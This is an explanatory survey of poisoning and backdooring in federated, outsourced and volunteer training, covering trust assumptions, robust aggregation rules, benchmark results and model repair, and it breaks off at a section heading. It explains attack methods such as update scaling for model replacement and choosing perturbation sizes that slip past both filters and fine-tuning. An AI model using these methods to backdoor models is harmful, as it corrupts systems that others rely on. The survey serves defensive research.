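# Trust assumptions and poisoning defences in federated and outsourced training

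## What are federated and outsourced training, and who can tamper with them?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records, and a central server merges the results. In outsourced training, one party has the data and the task, and pays another to do the whole computation. In both cases, someone relies on a model that other people helped to make, and those people can corrupt it on purpose, which researchers call poisoning. Every defence against poisoning assumes something, such as that the server or most of the participants are honest, and can fail if that assumption is false.

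### One round of federated training

A neural network is a long formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, of which there may be millions or billions. The developer usually sets them to small random values at first, so the network's initial answers are worthless. Training then repeats one step many times. The program takes a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the current answers are. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would rise, and moves every weight slightly in the opposite direction. In symbols, the update is w ← w − r∇ℓ(w), where w stands for the weights, r for the learning rate (which sets the size of the step) and ∇ℓ for the gradient of the loss. This method, called gradient descent, does not require all the examples to be stored in one place.

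Federated learning makes use of that freedom. Its participants are clients, each with its own data, and a server that coordinates them. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, describe a typical round in five steps:

1. The server picks some clients from those that qualify. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered connection.
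2. The chosen clients download the current global model and a training program.
3. Each client runs gradient descent on its own data and arrives at a local model.
4. Each client returns its update, the difference between its local model and the model it received, and the server combines the updates.
5. The server applies the result to the global model, and the next round begins.

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, write the last two steps as a formula:

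G' = G + (λ/N) Σ (L_i − G)

Here G is the global model at the start of the round and G' is the global model at the end. L_i is client i's local model, so L_i − G is that client's update. The sum Σ runs over the n clients in the round, and N is the number of clients in the whole system. The server sets the global learning rate λ, which controls how far one round can move the model. If λ = N/n, the factor in front of the sum is 1/n, and G' is the average of the local models.

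The number of clients matters for security because it affects how often a dishonest client can attack. By Avent and colleagues' estimates, a system that runs on phones may draw on a million to ten billion devices, use 50 to 5,000 of them in a round, and need 500 to 10,000 rounds. A system that joins organisations typically has between 2 and 100 clients, most of which take part in every round. A dishonest hospital in a group of ten can therefore attack in every round, while a dishonest phone may be chosen only once.

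Two further features of federated learning make a dishonest client hard to spot. The first is non-IID data. IID stands for "independent and identically distributed", meaning that every client's examples look like random draws from one common pool. Real clients rarely meet this condition. Avent and colleagues point out that pictures of kangaroos come almost entirely from Australia and zoos, that people write the same word with different slants and stroke widths, and that parked cars are covered in snow only in some places. Some clients also hold far more data than others. Honest updates therefore differ from one another, and a server that rejected every unusual update would exclude the clients whose data it most needs.

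Many designs also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates, because an individual update can leak the training examples behind it. This protects the clients' privacy, but if the sum is bad, the server cannot tell which client's update caused it. Any defence that inspects updates one by one is therefore incompatible with this form of secure aggregation.

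### Hired trainers and volunteers

The standard account of outsourced training as a security problem is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which considers a customer who lacks the computing power to train a network and turns to a cloud service. The customer supplies the training data and a description of the network, including the number and sizes of its layers, and the trainer returns the weights. Because the customer does not fully trust the trainer, the customer tests the network on held-out examples that the trainer has never seen and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a target. The target might come from a service contract or from a simpler model that the customer trained in-house.

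That test measures only behaviour on ordinary inputs. In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues trained a classifier of US road signs to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs whenever a particular sticker was on them, while its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. The flaw persisted after the network was retrained to recognise Swedish signs, where it did 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture. A trainer in this position can add or relabel examples, change the training settings, or write the weights by hand. Because the customer chooses the architecture, the trainer cannot add a second network to recognise the sticker and has to fit that ability into the network the customer asked for. The attacks in *BadNets* worked despite this constraint.

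*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) calls this situation full control, because the attacker is the trainer. The customer can then act only once the model is finished. Under partial control, an attacker can reach some of the data but an honest party runs the training, so a defender can also examine the dataset and the training itself.

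A third arrangement pools the machines of volunteers or paid strangers to train a model too large for any of them alone. *Go With The Flow* (2025) calls this volunteer computing, in which independent participants around the world lend their spare capacity. They contribute mainly hardware, whereas a federated client contributes private data. These runs have grown large. *Agora* (2026) describes one in which 330 contributors' machines, most with consumer graphics cards, and a few machines run by the operators trained a language model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a model of 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) by peers who could join and leave freely. Earlier projects of this kind had mostly admitted only contributors on an approved list. Without the list, more people can take part, but the project loses its simplest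 protection against saboteurs.

### What attackers corrupt, and to what end

In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples, and an unmodified training program then learns from them. In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates the model's weights or, in federated learning, the update that a client sends. According to the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025), model poisoning is most common in federated learning and in supply chains, where a supplier can slip malicious code into a model. In a federated system, data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, since corrupted examples do their harm by changing the client's update. A defence that could cope with any update would therefore cope with bad data too. But a defence against bad data may not stop model poisoning, because an attacker who writes the update directly can send one that training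 on real examples could not produce.

Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack makes the model worse in general. A backdoor leaves it working normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen, like the stop sign with the sticker. Backdoors are usually measured by their attack success rate, the share of those chosen inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. NIST notes that ordinary performance figures usually reveal untargeted attacks, though perhaps late. A backdoor leaves those figures almost unchanged, so a defender who monitors only accuracy will miss it.

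Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, count free-riders as harmful clients alongside attackers. Free-riders send noise or barely trained updates to save effort, but still collect the finished model. The term "Byzantine client" covers both groups, because it means any client that may send anything at all, whether by malice or by fault.

### How one client can dominate an average

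Averaging gives each client only a small share in the result, but a dishonest client can compensate by sending a larger update, because the formula doesn't limit an update's size. Suppose a system has N = 100 clients, ten of which take part in each round, and λ = 10. Each update is then multiplied by λ/N = 0.1. If a dishonest client wants to raise one weight from 0.50 to 0.80, an update of 0.30 would move the global model by only 0.03. An update of 3.00 would move it by the full 0.30, in addition to whatever the nine honest clients contribute.

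Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) did this to all the weights at once in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* and called it model replacement. The attacker trains a complete backdoored model and multiplies the resulting update by N/λ, so that the attacker's model replaces the global one after averaging. The replacement is only approximate because the honest updates are still in the sum. They nearly cancel out when the global model has almost finished learning, which is when the attack works best.

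In their experiments, one client selected for one round immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task. The rate then declined gradually as honest training continued. Data poisoning by one client in one round achieved nothing. When attacks on an image classifier were repeated, an attacker controlling 1% of the clients did as well as data poisoning with 20%. On a word-prediction task with about 80,000 clients, eight attackers were enough to reach a 50% success rate. Data poisoning needed far more clients to match that, either 400 (the figure in the paper's introduction) or about 2,000 (2.5% of all clients, the figure in its results).

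Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to working systems. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that research papers routinely assume too powerful an attacker. Many papers assume that a fixed number of malicious clients takes part in every round, whereas real servers choose clients at random. If a server picks 10 clients out of 100, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four selected in a given round. The chance that one particular client is selected five times in a row is 1 in 100,000. Chen and colleagues consider it realistic for 1% to 10% of clients to be malicious. They also found that scaling an update noticeably reduces the model's normal accuracy, which makes it a poor choice for an attacker trying to avoid detection.

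This last finding seems to conflict with Bagdasaryan and colleagues' result, probably because Chen and colleagues simulated different conditions, with uneven data, slow devices and unreliable connections. The case for scaling also depends on secure aggregation, because without it a server could notice an update many times the normal length. Five of the nine industrial platforms in Chen and colleagues' survey do not offer secure aggregation. But of the 14 industrial and academic platforms surveyed, only three list any aggregation rule designed to resist poisoning. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can scale by less than the full factor and still get a working backdoor. Random selection makes attacks rarer and less regular, but it does not make averaging resistant to them.

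### What defenders usually take for granted

The most common trust assumption is an honest majority. Andreina and colleagues require that fewer than half of the clients in each round be malicious, which is stricter than requiring an honest majority overall. If 10 out of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random each round, half or more of the ten will be malicious in about one round in 1,500. With 20 malicious clients, this happens in about one round in 40. Training can take thousands of rounds, so the per-round requirement can fail even when most clients are honest.

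Counting clients makes sense only if each one is a separate party. In a Sybil attack, a single attacker registers false clients until they form a majority. Fixed identities would prevent this and let a server keep a record of which clients had misbehaved, but systems that run on phones generally keep no client identifiers and are designed for a new sample of devices in each training round. It is much safer to assume that clients are separate parties when they are hospitals or banks, because these know one another by name.

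Most work on poisoning by clients also assumes an honest server. *FLAegis* (2025), a proposed defence, states that its aggregator is trustworthy. This assumption matters because whoever controls the server can degrade the model or plant a backdoor directly. Some defences also need earlier updates or models to be sound, because they compare new ones against them. If the operator of a machine isn't trusted, designers may use a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area that can report which program it is running. This still requires trust in the hardware and its maker.

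| Who may be dishonest | What that party can alter | What stands in its way | Usual trust assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients, including volunteers' machines | Their own data, their local training and the updates they send; false or colluding clients can act together | Random selection; no control over the aggregation rule or over honest clients | Honest majority, often in every round; fixed identities; for some defences a clean start |
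| Server | The choice of clients, the combination of updates and the global model itself | No access to raw data; under secure aggregation, no view of single updates | Honest server, or honest hardware that attests to the server's program |
| Hired trainer | Examples, labels, training settings and the final weights | The customer's architecture and an accuracy test on held-out data | Honest trainer, or honest hardware that attests to the training program |
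| Data supplier | Examples, and sometimes their labels | No access to the training program or the weights | Mostly clean data and an honest party in charge of training |

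## At which points in training can a defence act, and what must it be able to see?

A defender can screen the data before training, filter or limit the updates during a round, test the new global model after a round, or repair the final model after training. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) sorts published defences by stage and by what the server must know. Most of them run on the server, just before it combines the updates. The server has the most evidence then, but only if it can read each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents.

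| Point | What the defender does | What the defender must see or control | Why that may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Screens the examples | The raw data, and whatever happens to it afterwards | Federated clients keep their data; a hired trainer can change the data after the screening |
| During a round | Drops, reweights or shortens updates | Usually each client's update; for some rules, a clean reference too | Secure aggregation shows only the sum; the server may hold no data |
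| After a round | Tests the new global model | The global model and suitable test examples | Nobody testing the model knows the backdoor's trigger |
| After training | Fine-tunes or retrains the model | The model, with either clean data or a full record of past updates | The server may have neither |

### Screening the data before training

A party that holds the training examples can search for wrong labels or suspicious content and delete them. A federated server cannot do this, because the examples never leave the clients. Honest clients could screen their own data, but a dishonest client would skip the step. In outsourced training, the customer can screen the data before handing it over, but the trainer can alter it afterwards. Screening is therefore most useful when an honest party runs the training and distrusts only the data suppliers.

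A defence that screens training data can still fail. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model, making it behave in harmful ways its developers did not intend.

### Filtering and limiting updates during a round

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server adds up the updates with any fixed, non-zero weights, such as weights based on how much data each client holds, a single dishonest client that knows the other updates can cancel them and set the total to anything it likes. A robust rule therefore has to use the updates themselves to determine how much each one counts.

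Suppose five clients propose changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 9.0 to one model weight, and the last client is dishonest. The plain average is 2.02, far from any honest client's proposal, and four well-known rules for combining the proposals give results closer to the honest values.

Under the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the proposed changes for each weight separately and uses the middle one, here 0.3. Under the trimmed mean, it sorts them the same way but discards the k largest and the k smallest and averages the rest. With k = 1 the result is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.33. The server must set k to at least the number of dishonest clients and less than half the number of updates.

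*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proves bounds on the error left by the trimmed mean and the median. Part of the trimmed mean's error is proportional to the share of clients that are dishonest. That part shrinks if each client has more data, but recruiting more clients does not reduce it. The median's bound has an extra term but requires weaker assumptions.

Neither rule removes the attacker's influence. Without the fifth client, the median in the example would be 0.25, so the attacker has moved it by 0.05. That is very little for one weight, but a network has millions. If an attacker moves each of a million weights by 0.05 in the direction it wants, the model moves a distance of 0.05 × √1,000,000 = 50. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this build-up, with two malicious clients out of 20, to break a related rule that takes the median of several group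 averages.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. The server assumes that at most f of the n updates are dishonest and gives each update g_i a score:

s(i) = Σ ‖g_i − g_j‖²

The sum runs over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to g_i, and ‖g_i − g_j‖ is the distance between two updates. The server then applies only the update with the lowest score. In the example, f = 1, so each score covers the two nearest neighbours. The update 0.2 has the lowest score, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, while 9.0 scores about 148. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

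The restriction to near neighbours is essential. If the server compared each update with all the others, some attackers could send extreme updates to drag the centre of the whole group away from the honest clients, and an accomplice could get its own update selected by placing it at that new centre. Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum resists such collusion, but only under demanding conditions. The first is that 2f + 2 < n, which allows three dishonest clients in a round of ten. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random, about one round in 120 will include four or more of them.

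The proof also requires honest updates to be independent estimates of the same gradient, with little noise. For ten clients of which three may be dishonest, the formula in the proof implies that the typical error of an honest update must be less than about a ninth of the true gradient's length. Larger batches reduce the error, but the gradient shrinks as training nears its end, which lowers this limit. Non-IID data also break the assumption that all honest clients are estimating the same gradient.

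Norm clipping makes no attempt to identify bad updates. The server chooses a maximum length M, replaces each update g_i by

g_i / max(1, ‖g_i‖/M)

and averages the results. Updates shorter than M stay as they are, while longer ones keep their direction and shrink to length M. With M = 0.5 the dishonest 9.0 becomes 0.5, and the average is 0.32.

Of these rules, clipping is the easiest to reconcile with secure aggregation, because the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all require the server to compare individual updates. Each client could attach a range proof, which shows cryptographically that a hidden value lies within agreed limits. The server would then know that every update was short enough without reading any of them. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) described efficient range proofs as an open problem. By 2025, Fenaux and colleagues considered them practical.

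Experiments in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* showed that clipping considerably limited the backdoors known at the time. The paper also warned that an attacker could design the most damaging update that fits within the clipping limit and repeat it over many rounds. All four rules use only the current round's updates, and such memoryless rules have been proven to be capable of failing over time.

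### Giving the server a clean reference

These rules infer what is normal from the clients, so they fail if most of the clients in a round are dishonest. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a standard of its own. The server's operator collects a root dataset, a small set of clean examples for the same task, and in every round the server trains on it just as a client would. The resulting server update g_0 is the reference. The server then does the following:

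1. It computes the cosine of the angle between each client's update and g_0. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.
2. It sets the client's trust score to that cosine, or to 0 if the cosine is negative.
3. It rescales every client's update to the length of g_0.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

Take a model with two weights and a server update of (1, 0). Three clients send (3, 4), (10, 0) and (−5, 0). The first update has length 5 and a cosine of 3/5, so its trust score is 0.6 and its rescaled version is (0.6, 0.8). The second points exactly the same way as the server's update and scores 1, but rescaling cuts it to (1, 0), so its great length gains it nothing. The third points the opposite way and scores 0. The result is

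[0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (1, 0)] / 1.6 = (0.85, 0.3)

A plain average would have been about (2.67, 1.33).

Cao and colleagues used FLTrust with fewer than 100 root examples to train a handwritten-digit classifier while 60% of the clients colluded in an attack designed against FLTrust. The error rate was 4%, the same as for plain averaging with no attack. By contrast, an attack tailored to Krum raised the error of a Krum-trained model from 10% to 90%. FLTrust can start in the first round because the server computes a new reference each round and does not depend on earlier rounds having been clean.

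FLTrust does not need an honest majority, but it needs clean, representative root data on the server. Cao and colleagues report that it works well as long as the root data do not differ too much from the clients' data overall. Such data can be hard to get, since federated learning is attractive precisely when nobody can gather a representative sample in one place. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that holding clean data on the server contradicts the privacy promise of federated learning, and calls the assumption unrealistic. This objection seems too strong for a task where a hundred public or volunteered examples would be enough, but it is fair where every example is a medical record.

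Known honest clients can serve as the reference instead. In *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the server must know at least two clients that are certainly honest. It reduces all the updates to the two directions in which they vary most, then looks for the cluster of honest updates, using the distance between two trusted clients to decide how close counts as similar. The server needs no data, but it needs clients with fixed identities and some outside reason to trust particular ones. A group of hospitals could meet these conditions more easily than a network of phones.

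### Comparing defences under one set-up

In most papers that propose a defence, the researchers choose their own test conditions. In 2025 two groups published benchmarks that test many defences under the same conditions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran 15 attacks against 17 defences in a benchmark called FLPoison. They used two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). With two training algorithms and the data divided either evenly or unevenly, this made 2,040 combinations. Every client took part in every round.

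Dao and colleagues studied only backdoors. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the server drew ten of 100 clients per round, the data were non-IID and the attacker controlled 10% of the clients. The server could read every update but had no clean data, so it could not use FLTrust. In the main test, malicious clients attacked over 300 rounds, whenever the server selected them. In another, all the malicious clients took part in a single round and scaled up their updates.

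The table shows percentages. Higher is better for accuracy, and lower is better for attack success.

| Rule | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, MNIST / CIFAR-10 (Zhang and colleagues) | Attack success, MNIST (Zhang and colleagues) | Success of a 300-round backdoor attack, CIFAR-10 (Dao and colleagues) | Success of a one-round scaled attack, CIFAR-10 (Dao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4 / 57.2 | 76.7 | 58.2 | 99.4 |
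| Median | 72.5 / 68.8 | 42.4 | 59.5 | 49.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 / 61.8 | 69.2 | 82.6 | 0.8 |
| Krum | 58.4 / 60.2 | 29.1 | 5.1 | 75.8 |
| Norm clipping | 77.9 / 65.4 | 75.6 | 48.9 | 0.0 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 / 72.0 | 18.8 | not tested | not tested |

Some of these defences did worse than plain averaging with no defence. On MNIST, Krum and the trimmed mean gave lower accuracy than plain averaging under untargeted attack, and in the 300-round test the trimmed mean let the backdoor succeed more often. Norm clipping helped a good deal against untargeted attacks but barely reduced the success of backdoors in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

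The last two columns show that how well each defence works depends on the attack. The trimmed mean and norm clipping stopped the scaled attack almost completely, because scaled updates stand out, but failed against patient attackers who sent modest updates. Krum stopped the patient attackers but failed against the scaled attack. Dao and colleagues explain that the scaled malicious updates were far from the honest ones but close to one another, so Krum gave them good scores.

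FLTrust did best overall in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and its lead was greatest on uneven (non-IID) data. In the non-IID trials, it was the only defence to keep accuracy near 80%, averaged over untargeted attacks. In one set of MNIST trials, the median defence's accuracy dropped from 91.9% on evenly divided data to 52.3% on uneven data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence is available for non-IID data.

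The two benchmarks give conflicting results for FLAME, a defence that groups updates by direction, discards the outliers, clips the rest and adds random noise. It was among the best in Zhang and colleagues' tests. In Dao and colleagues' tests, it caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates in the simplest backdoor attack, which succeeded 84% of the time. Random selection and attackers who poison only part of each batch probably explain much of the difference, since both make malicious updates less distinct.

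IBA is a stronger attack in which the attacker keeps optimising the trigger during training. Against it, every update-combining rule in the table that Dao and colleagues tested let through 100% of the chosen inputs on CIFAR-10. Failure to block poison only partly explains this result, because such triggers also exploit weaknesses that an honestly trained model already has. They worked on up to 60% of test images before the attacker had sent any poisoned update.

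Dao and colleagues also favoured the defender by starting with a model trained without attackers, then giving each defence a further attack-free warm-up, which lasted 300 rounds on CIFAR-10. Their results therefore do not cover attackers who are present from the start.

Khan and colleagues examined 50 published defence papers for causes of over-optimistic results and identified six recurring faults. About 30% of the papers used only MNIST, which is so easy to learn that attacks do little harm to models trained on it. About half used evenly distributed data. About 40% used a slow training algorithm, and a similar share tested only crude attacks such as random noise or flipped labels. Only 24% considered systems with very large numbers of devices, and 4% reported how individual clients fared.

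They then re-tested three defences to see how much these choices matter. With 20% of clients malicious, the trimmed mean lost less than 1% of its accuracy on MNIST but up to 50% on CIFAR-10. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its history and expels clients that stray from the prediction. It made no mistakes on MNIST with slightly altered data, but missed every malicious client on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer. Handwriting differs so much between people that the honest updates are widely spread, and a malicious one no longer stands out.

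Faulty tests can also exaggerate the danger. On a language task with about 300,000 clients, Khan and colleagues found that an untargeted attack had no effect on plain averaging when fewer than 2% of the clients were malicious. To reach the 20% that tests customarily assume, an attacker would have had to control about 60,000 devices. Huge phone networks therefore have less need for complicated filtering than the benchmarks suggest, at least against untargeted attacks.

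### Testing the global model after a round

Once the server has combined the updates, anyone with the new global model and some examples can test it. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because the tester doesn't need to see individual updates. The tests can run on the clients, which have the data that the server lacks. BaFFLe does this, and so does DTrust, which *CELEST* (Ongun, Boboila and colleagues, 2022) introduces for organisations that jointly train a detector of malicious web traffic.

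In DTrust, each client tests the new global model on its own data and alerts the server if performance has dropped sharply. The server then inspects the individual updates, identifies the clients responsible and removes them. This inspection, unlike the clients' tests, is incompatible with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. Ongun and colleagues also assume that most of the client organisations act in good faith and want to help. In one trial, poisoning cut the detector's score from 0.93 to 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and DTrust brought it back to 0.93.

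A test like this can detect only the faults that the testers' examples reveal, and honest clients are unlikely to have examples that contain a backdoor's trigger.

Other defences at this stage involve no testing. In CRFL, for example, the server limits the size of the global model's weights after each round and adds random noise, which is meant to blur any backdoor. The server needs to see only the global model. In Zhang and colleagues' MNIST tests, however, CRFL barely reduced the attack success rate, from 76.7% with plain averaging to 76.0%.

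Ensemble FL, another defence in Khan and colleagues' survey, builds one model from each possible group of clients of a given size, and the models vote on each answer. With 20 clients, two of them dishonest, and groups of three, about 72% of the groups contain no dishonest client. But this requires 1,140 models, and the server must be able to combine the clients' models in any way it chooses.

### Repairing the model afterwards

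Defenders often identify malicious clients only after many rounds, when the global model is already corrupt. They cannot simply restore an earlier version, because they do not know when the attack began. Retraining from the beginning without the malicious clients would work, but every remaining client would have to repeat its computation.

Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, cut that cost by having the server estimate most of the work. During the original training, the server stores the global model and every client's update from each round. After somebody has identified the malicious clients, the server removes them and restarts from a fresh model. For each remaining client it estimates

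new update ≈ old update + H × (new global model − old global model)

where H is an approximation of how the client's gradient changes as the weights change. The server calculates H from the stored history. Since errors accumulate, it asks clients for real updates in the first T_w rounds, in every T_c-th round after that and in the last T_f rounds. It also asks whenever an estimate looks implausibly large. In a run of 200 rounds with all three settings at 10, the clients would have to compute in at least 10 + 180/10 + 10 = 38 rounds.

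In one MNIST experiment, 40 malicious clients had planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover reduced its success rate to 1%, as full retraining did, but required 88% less computation and communication from clients on average. Khan and colleagues found it less effective on harder tasks. After an attack, the recovered model was 11 percentage points less accurate than the original attack-free model on FEMNIST and 19 points less accurate on CIFAR-10. In one comparison, retraining from scratch for the same number of real rounds gave about 80% accuracy, against 76% for FedRecover.

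Storage is also a problem for FedRecover, since even the small MNIST model required about 200 gigabytes of saved updates. Phones that take part only once or twice leave too little history for its estimates, and secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing individual updates, so it cannot save them. FedRecover is plausible almost exclusively for a few organisations that already let the server read their updates.

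Fine-tuning requires only the finished model and a small clean dataset, with no need for the training history. The defender continues training the model on the clean data in the hope that it will unlearn the backdoor. Fenaux and colleagues' version starts with large steps to dislodge the backdoor, and limits the size of each gradient so that they do not wreck the model. If the backdoor is deeply embedded, though, the training needed to remove it may also destroy the model's useful abilities.

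### Combining filters with repair

Fenaux and colleagues argue that filtering and fine-tuning fail against opposite kinds of attack. They measure an attack by δ, the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. When δ is large, malicious updates stand out, so a filter can discard them or a limit can shrink them. Updates from an attack with a small δ get through, but they change the model so little that fine-tuning can undo the damage.

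Suppose a filter stops every backdoor with δ above δ₁, and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with δ below δ₂. An attacker can evade both by choosing a δ between δ₂ and δ₁, but only if δ₂ is smaller than δ₁. This would also explain why combining similar defences achieves little. For example, fine-tuning and pruning (deleting parts of the network) together still miss large deviations.

To test the idea, Fenaux and colleagues assumed an attacker that knows the defence in full and sees all the honest updates before sending its own. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, this attacker defeated every defence they tried when each was used alone. One malicious client was enough against Krum, norm clipping or fine-tuning, two against FLAME, and four against Multi-Metrics, a filter that combines several measures of distance.

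Fine-tuning combined with FLAME, Krum or Multi-Metrics held even against eight malicious clients, and also on non-IID data and on MNIST. Norm clipping with fine-tuning failed against four malicious clients, and two versions of the median-of-averages rule with fine-tuning failed against two, the same number as without fine-tuning. Picking one defence of each kind is therefore not enough, because protection depends on the particular pair.

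"Held" is a lenient term here, since Fenaux and colleagues count a defence as broken only if the backdoor works more than half the time. Against the three successful combinations on CIFAR-10, the backdoor still worked on 14%, 27% and 36% of the chosen inputs. The models' ordinary accuracy was 75% to 80%, compared with 83% for an undefended model attacked by one client. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that there is no gap, but their evidence depends on how good their attacks were, and they did not prove that no better attack exists.

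The combined defence also has the requirements of both its parts. The server must be able to read individual updates, and it needs clean data, which in these experiments was 2,000 images, or 4% of the training set. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the data could come from a trusted client, a public source or users who volunteer. A customer who hires an outside trainer can use only the fine-tuning half, because the filters need control of the training loop. Fine-tuning alone failed when one client in 20 was malicious.

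## How do honest updates behave when a model has just been initialised?

Honest updates tend to be large and erratic in the first rounds of training and small near the end. Many defences look for updates that differ from the norm, so a detector tuned to one stage of training can fail in another.

### The first steps from random weights

Developers give a new network random weights because units that start with the same weights would receive the same gradients and remain identical. On a task with ten classes, a newly initialised network is right about 10% of the time, but the first training steps improve it quickly.

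Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, measured how gradients and weights change early in the training of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, in ordinary training without clients. During the first ten steps on CIFAR-10, the gradients were very large, the weights moved rapidly away from their starting values, and many weights changed sign. The gradients shrank to a minimum after about 200 steps, then grew again and settled by step 500. Accuracy reached 55% after 400 steps and nearly 80% after 2,000, and finished at 91.5%. *Sign Lock-In* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the early sign changes. Under its assumptions, a weight that has not come close to zero early in training is unlikely to change sign later.

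A federated round can contain many training steps. In *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated* (2024), each client took 500 steps before returning an update. If those models had followed ResNet-20's timetable, the most turbulent period would have fallen entirely within the first round. Even so, for a while, combining the clients' models caused large spikes in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The spikes subsided as the clients' models converged on common weights, which happened sooner in larger models. No attacker was present, so a server that flagged sudden deterioration would have raised false alarms.

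The length of an update can also jump when no client is malicious. Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, trained a classifier of handwritten characters with settings tuned for ten clients per round, then raised the number of clients. Training never collapsed with ten clients, but with 800, accuracy fell by at least half in a single round in 80% of the runs. Each collapse came with a spike in the length of the combined update. Charles and colleagues attribute this to honest clients whose data the current model fits badly. Clipping with a limit that adapts to the updates' lengths prevented every collapse.

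### Do honest clients agree more early or late?

Some rules, such as FLTrust, depend on the direction of updates, and measurements of how closely honest updates align seem to conflict. Charles and colleagues found that the average cosine between honest updates fell close to zero after a small number of rounds, so agreement was highest at the start. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), which trains language models on poorly connected machines, reports a cosine of about 0.1 at the start, about 0 for most of training and about −0.1 at the end. A cosine of 0.1 is well above chance, because two random directions in a space of a million weights typically have a cosine of about 0.001.

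Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Where to Begin?*, describe the updates of clients that start from random weights as almost orthogonal (at right angles), and do not single out an early period of agreement. They divided CIFAR-10 very unevenly, so each client held mostly a few kinds of object, which may explain the difference. Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CHG*, take the opposite view to Charles and colleagues, that early updates are large and highly variable and late ones become increasingly similar.

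Much of this conflict disappears if direction and distance are kept apart. Two updates of equal length L whose cosine is c lie at a distance of

L × √(2 − 2c)

Suppose that two honest updates have length L = 10 and cosine similarity c = 0.1 early in training, and L = 0.1 and c = −0.1 late in training. The distance between them falls from 13.4 to 0.15, so the late updates are about 90 times closer together even though they agree less in direction. Honest updates can therefore appear to agree more as training proceeds when judged by distance, as in Krum, and less when judged by angle, as in FLTrust.

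Low agreement in direction among honest updates also helps attackers who collude. If m honest clients send updates of length L at right angles to one another, the sum has a length of only L√m. If k attackers all send the same update of length L, their sum has a length of kL. In a round of 50 clients, seven such attackers contribute 7L and the 43 honest clients about 6.6L, so 14% of the clients can outweigh the rest without sending any update longer than L. If the honest updates had a cosine of 0.1 with one another, it would take 14 attackers to outweigh the remaining clients.

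### Why a fixed threshold fails

Suppose a server flags updates by their length (all numbers here are invented). It observes some calm rounds in the middle of training, when honest updates have an average length of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. It sets its limit three standard deviations above the average, at 2.9, and applies it to ten clients, one of which is malicious.

| Round | Length of the nine honest updates | Length of the malicious update | Honest updates flagged | Malicious update flagged? |
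|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 to 10 | 9 | 9 of 9 | Yes |
| 35 | 1.4 to 2.6 | 9 | 0 of 9 | Yes |
| 90 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 2.8 | 0 of 9 | No |

In round 2 the server flags every client's update. If it drops the flagged updates, it has nothing left to combine, and if it permanently expels the clients, training ends. In round 90 it accepts a malicious update seven times as long as the longest honest one.

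A limit that moves with the updates does better. Suppose the server flags any update longer than three times the round's median, and the medians in rounds 2, 35 and 90 are 8, 2 and 0.3, giving limits of 24, 6 and 0.9. The server flags no honest clients and catches the attacker in rounds 35 and 90, but it misses the attacker in round 2, when a length of 9 is unremarkable. It would accept an update of length 24 in that round, so an attacker can send much longer updates at the start than at the end. The median is also reliable only if most clients are honest.

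### Waiting before excluding anyone

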